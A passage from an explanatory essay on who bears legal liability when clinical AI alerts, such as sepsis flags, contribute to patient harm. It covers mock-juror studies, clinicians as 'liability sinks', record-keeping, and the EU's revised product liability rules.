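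If a sepsis flag comes with a statement that clinicians should not use it as the sole basis for a diagnosis, its maker could argue that a clinician who relied on the flag alone misused the product. The patient's lawyer could reply that the maker had good reason to expect this, because the FDA lists overreliance among the risks of such software. Mello considers it unsettled in American law whether a developer owes patients any duty when a human makes the final decision.

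Contracts also divide the cost of liability between the hospital and the developer. Mello and Guha advise American hospitals to bargain for indemnities, under which the developer pays for errors in the software's output and the hospital pays for poor deployment or misuse. They think hospitals have strong bargaining power because many developers are competing for their business. A small hospital that accepts a standard licence may not get these indemnities. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that vendors commonly disclaim responsibility in their terms of service.

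Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, expect patients in England and Wales to sue the clinician's employer rather than the software company. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not appear to cover software supplied without hardware. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, so a patient with a claim against an NHS doctor can seek damages from an employer that is able to pay. The clinician can seek a contribution from the software company under a 1978 act, but must first establish that the company is liable, and the company's contract may exclude such claims.

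Published decisions are too few to show how courts will treat alerts. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 American court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injury from AI or other software, including software outside health care. None of the decisions they describe in their brief involves a sepsis or deterioration alert. More recently, the law firm HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* found no clear framework for claims against AI developers. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so disputes over alerts may have ended without a public record.

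A Minnesota jury awarded $20.6 million in a missed sepsis case, although the evidence was a blood test rather than an alert. *Ignored Red Flags in ED Missed Sepsis Claims* (2018) describes the case of a 30-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with fever and chills shortly after giving birth. Her white cell count was high and her platelet count was abnormally low. Staff diagnosed a urinary infection and sent her home with amoxicillin. She returned twelve hours later after losing consciousness, and she died.

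### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the study of Duke's Sepsis Watch, calls the person nearest to a failing automated system a "moral crumple zone". She means that the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Lawton and colleagues apply this idea to clinicians in England and Wales. They coin the term "liability sink" for the clinician, by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip. Their example is software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it, but may not know that the model is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The recommendation may also make the doctor doubt a sound judgment. NHS guidance nevertheless reserves the final decision for a health professional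 and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it. A patient's lawyer has good reason to bring the claim against the doctor, because proving that a doctor was careless costs less than proving that a model was defective.

Vicarious liability can make the employer pay, but it still requires a finding that the clinician was at fault, and a lawsuit can damage the clinician's career and health even when the employer pays. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, a 2023 ethics paper, adds that a company that never has to pay for wrong output has little incentive to improve it beyond what profit requires.

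The best reply to Lawton's team is that some facts are available only to the person who examines the patient. A software maker could not have seen the catheter below Hart's patient's collarbone, and so could not have decided about her fluid as well as he did. Patients also want a particular person to answer for their treatment. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one patient in a focus group said, "There has to be a physician behind it." Physicians in the same study accepted the responsibility but objected that they had no control over how the systems worked.

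This reply is convincing only if the clinician was free to act on the examination, which is doubtful when an alert comes with orders and a time limit. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians could fairly accept liability if software displayed relevant data or predicted the effect of each option, without recommending one.

Some people also defend holding clinicians liable because they think it should make them more careful. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested a version of this claim on 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then revise the diagnosis. The researchers divided the physicians into groups and told each group something different about responsibility.

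| Statement about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminder of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Telling them that responsibility was shared equally may have made them less accurate, though that result could be due to chance, and their confidence clearly matched their accuracy less well. The reminders worked best, but they are a feature of the screen, not a liability rule. The experiment had only 24 physicians in each group, none of whom faced a real lawsuit, and frequent reminders could lose their effect, as alerts do. It therefore gives little support to the idea that physicians take more care when they face more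 blame, and it also suggests a risk in dividing responsibility so vaguely that nobody feels it.

### Dividing responsibility by what each party controls

A middle view is that each party should answer for what it can control. The clinician would answer for the decision about the individual patient. The hospital would answer for choosing the software, setting the threshold, providing enough staff to respond and monitoring the results. The maker would answer for the software's performance and for disclosing its limits. The American Medical Association similarly argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the risk.

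This view fits existing law better than it may seem. Lawton and colleagues note that in England and Wales a patient can already sue a hospital for its own failures, such as not training staff to use the technology. But that claim needs more evidence than one against the doctor, including proof that the hospital's failure caused the injury. The patient would have to obtain the alert's settings, staffing records and internal reviews, whereas the doctor's error may be visible in the chart.

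Courts would also need a way to judge whether a hospital was negligent in its choice of alert threshold. Any threshold, including San Diego's, misses some patients in exchange for fewer false alarms, so a missed patient doesn't by itself prove that the hospital chose badly. Better evidence of negligence would be that the hospital copied a threshold from elsewhere without testing it, or kept its threshold after its own reviews showed that staff could not keep up with the alerts.

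This approach would widen the inquiry in Mr. Park's case without deciding the outcome in advance. The court would ask what the nurse could have noticed, whether the hospital had dropped its older screening, and whether the maker knew the software worked poorly after surgery.

### How mock jurors and the public assign blame

Juries decide most American malpractice trials, and researchers have used invented cases to study how jurors might judge a clinician who disagrees with AI. These experiments concern scans and cancer drugs rather than sepsis alerts.

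Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality. The researchers randomly varied what the AI had found. The figures here are for a missed brain bleed.

| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
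| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" results were wrong | One-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, yet the AI's finding made jurors much more likely to blame the radiologist. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and says they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know its error rates. A clinician who overrode a sepsis alert would therefore want the jury to hear that about six in seven such alerts are false. The hospital might be more reluctant to share that figure, because a jury could ask why it had bought the software.

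*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a 2026 account from Penn State, describes a follow-up study in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag.

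The radiologist who read the scan only once did look at the evidence after the flag, as the usual rule requires, but this did not satisfy most jurors. If jurors judge sepsis alerts in the same way, a clinician who examines the patient after an alert and then overrides it may still be vulnerable. An independent assessment charted before the alert could help. However, the second reading of the scan did not prevent the error. Jurors favored the more careful process because under negligence law they must judge how much care was taken, but their verdicts do not show which process is safer.

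*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared Americans with Germans because German courts rely heavily on physicians they appoint as experts. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose and whether the physician accepted it. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table regroups the average ratings by the dose the patient received. It shows 6.07 for one average that the paper misprints as 60.07.

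| Group | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whatever the AI had said. The worst position was to depart from both. These differences are small on a seven-point scale, and the average rating was above the midpoint in every group, even though the patient always came to harm. The American results match those of an earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

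For a sepsis alert, liability would therefore depend largely on what counts as standard care. If the patient is not in shock and sepsis is only possible, the international guidelines call for rapid assessment first, so a clinician who examines the patient and waits to treat is departing from the alert but not from the guidelines. If a hospital protocol ordered treatment after every alert, the same clinician would appear to depart from both.

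The public also blames hospitals. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that people held hospitals more responsible, and were more inclined to complain or take legal action, when AI was involved in an error than when a physician acted alone. The reaction was weaker when the physician had worked actively with the AI. Citeline's *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong?* reported a survey of over 1,000 endoscopy patients, most of whom held both the hospital and the doctor responsible for an AI device's mistakes.

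### What the record can prove

A patient's lawyer can use an alert system's log to show when an alert appeared, who opened it and which answer they chose. But, as in San Diego, the log can't show whether anyone examined the patient.

Pamela Popp, a lawyer and risk manager, warns in *Ignored Red Flags in ED Missed Sepsis Claims* that American patients can use disregarded sepsis alerts as evidence of negligence. She says clinicians who disagree with an alert "need to do more than just click it closed" and should record that they considered sepsis and which findings counted against it. Popp thinks such a note helps the defence even if the reasoning turns out to be wrong, because the jury only has to believe that the clinician weighed the available information. An explanation written before the patient got worse is also more credible than one written afterwards.

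Mello advises hospitals to keep the software's inputs, output and version as well. Without them, it may be impossible to reconstruct a score from two years earlier once the vendor has updated the model. A nurse who passes an alert to a physician should also record whom they told and what the physician answered. Otherwise, someone reading the chart may conclude that the nurse did nothing.

The same records can count against the hospital. If monthly reports show that staff left most night-time alerts unanswered, and managers still added no one to the shift, a lawyer could argue that the hospital knew about the problem. That argument would help a clinician who had too many patients to see. The legal risk might also tempt a hospital to stop collecting the reports, although it needs them to make the alert safer.

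Clinicians may protect themselves by treating patients who don't need treatment. A patient with untreated sepsis can show the jury a serious injury and a logged alert, whereas needless antibiotics may cause a resistant infection months later that nobody connects with the original decision. Popp adds that jurors see giving antibiotics as very easy, so an argument about limiting their use is hard to win. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, describes the same pressure in his field: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects the result to be extra scans and anxiety for patients.

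Mental health clinicians interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (2022) also worried that patients or families could sue them if software flagged a suicide risk and they failed to act or acted too slowly. They saw a flag as different from the same information in a colleague's notes. The interviews and juror experiments show why a clinician might overtreat, but they did not measure whether stored alerts lead to more treatment. Hospitals could check by comparing antibiotic use in patients with similar scores before and after they begin storing each response to an alert.

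Deleting the logs would remove evidence that patients, clinicians and hospitals need after an error. A better protection is a written policy that treats a reasoned override as proper care. The policy would not bind a court, but it would make it harder to argue that overriding an alert was itself a breach.

### Reform and the EU's new product liability rules

According to Lawton and colleagues, Smith and Fotheringham propose that clinicians and software companies pay into a shared insurance scheme. Patients could then be compensated without one side bearing the whole cost. Contributions would have to reflect each party's share of the risk, or a company with poor software would pay no more than one with good software. Mello and Guha instead want American policymakers to require developers to disclose more about how they train their models, which would help hospitals prevent injuries.

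The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether or not it comes with hardware. Patients have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. Makers are also liable for defects that their updates introduce, and a contract with the hospital can't remove the patient's claim.

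These rules address most of the obstacles that Lawton's team describes in England and Wales, where the 1987 act still applies. But makers will not be liable for every missed case of sepsis. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a company that states that its alert misses one patient in five can argue that nobody was entitled to expect more. The "not the sole basis" wording would help the maker, but the court must also consider the product's foreseeable use.

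Each EU member state still sets its own rules for negligence claims against hospitals and clinicians. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The old product liability rules continue to apply to alerts placed on the market before December 2026, so a patient harmed by one in 2027 may still find the clinician the easiest person to sue.
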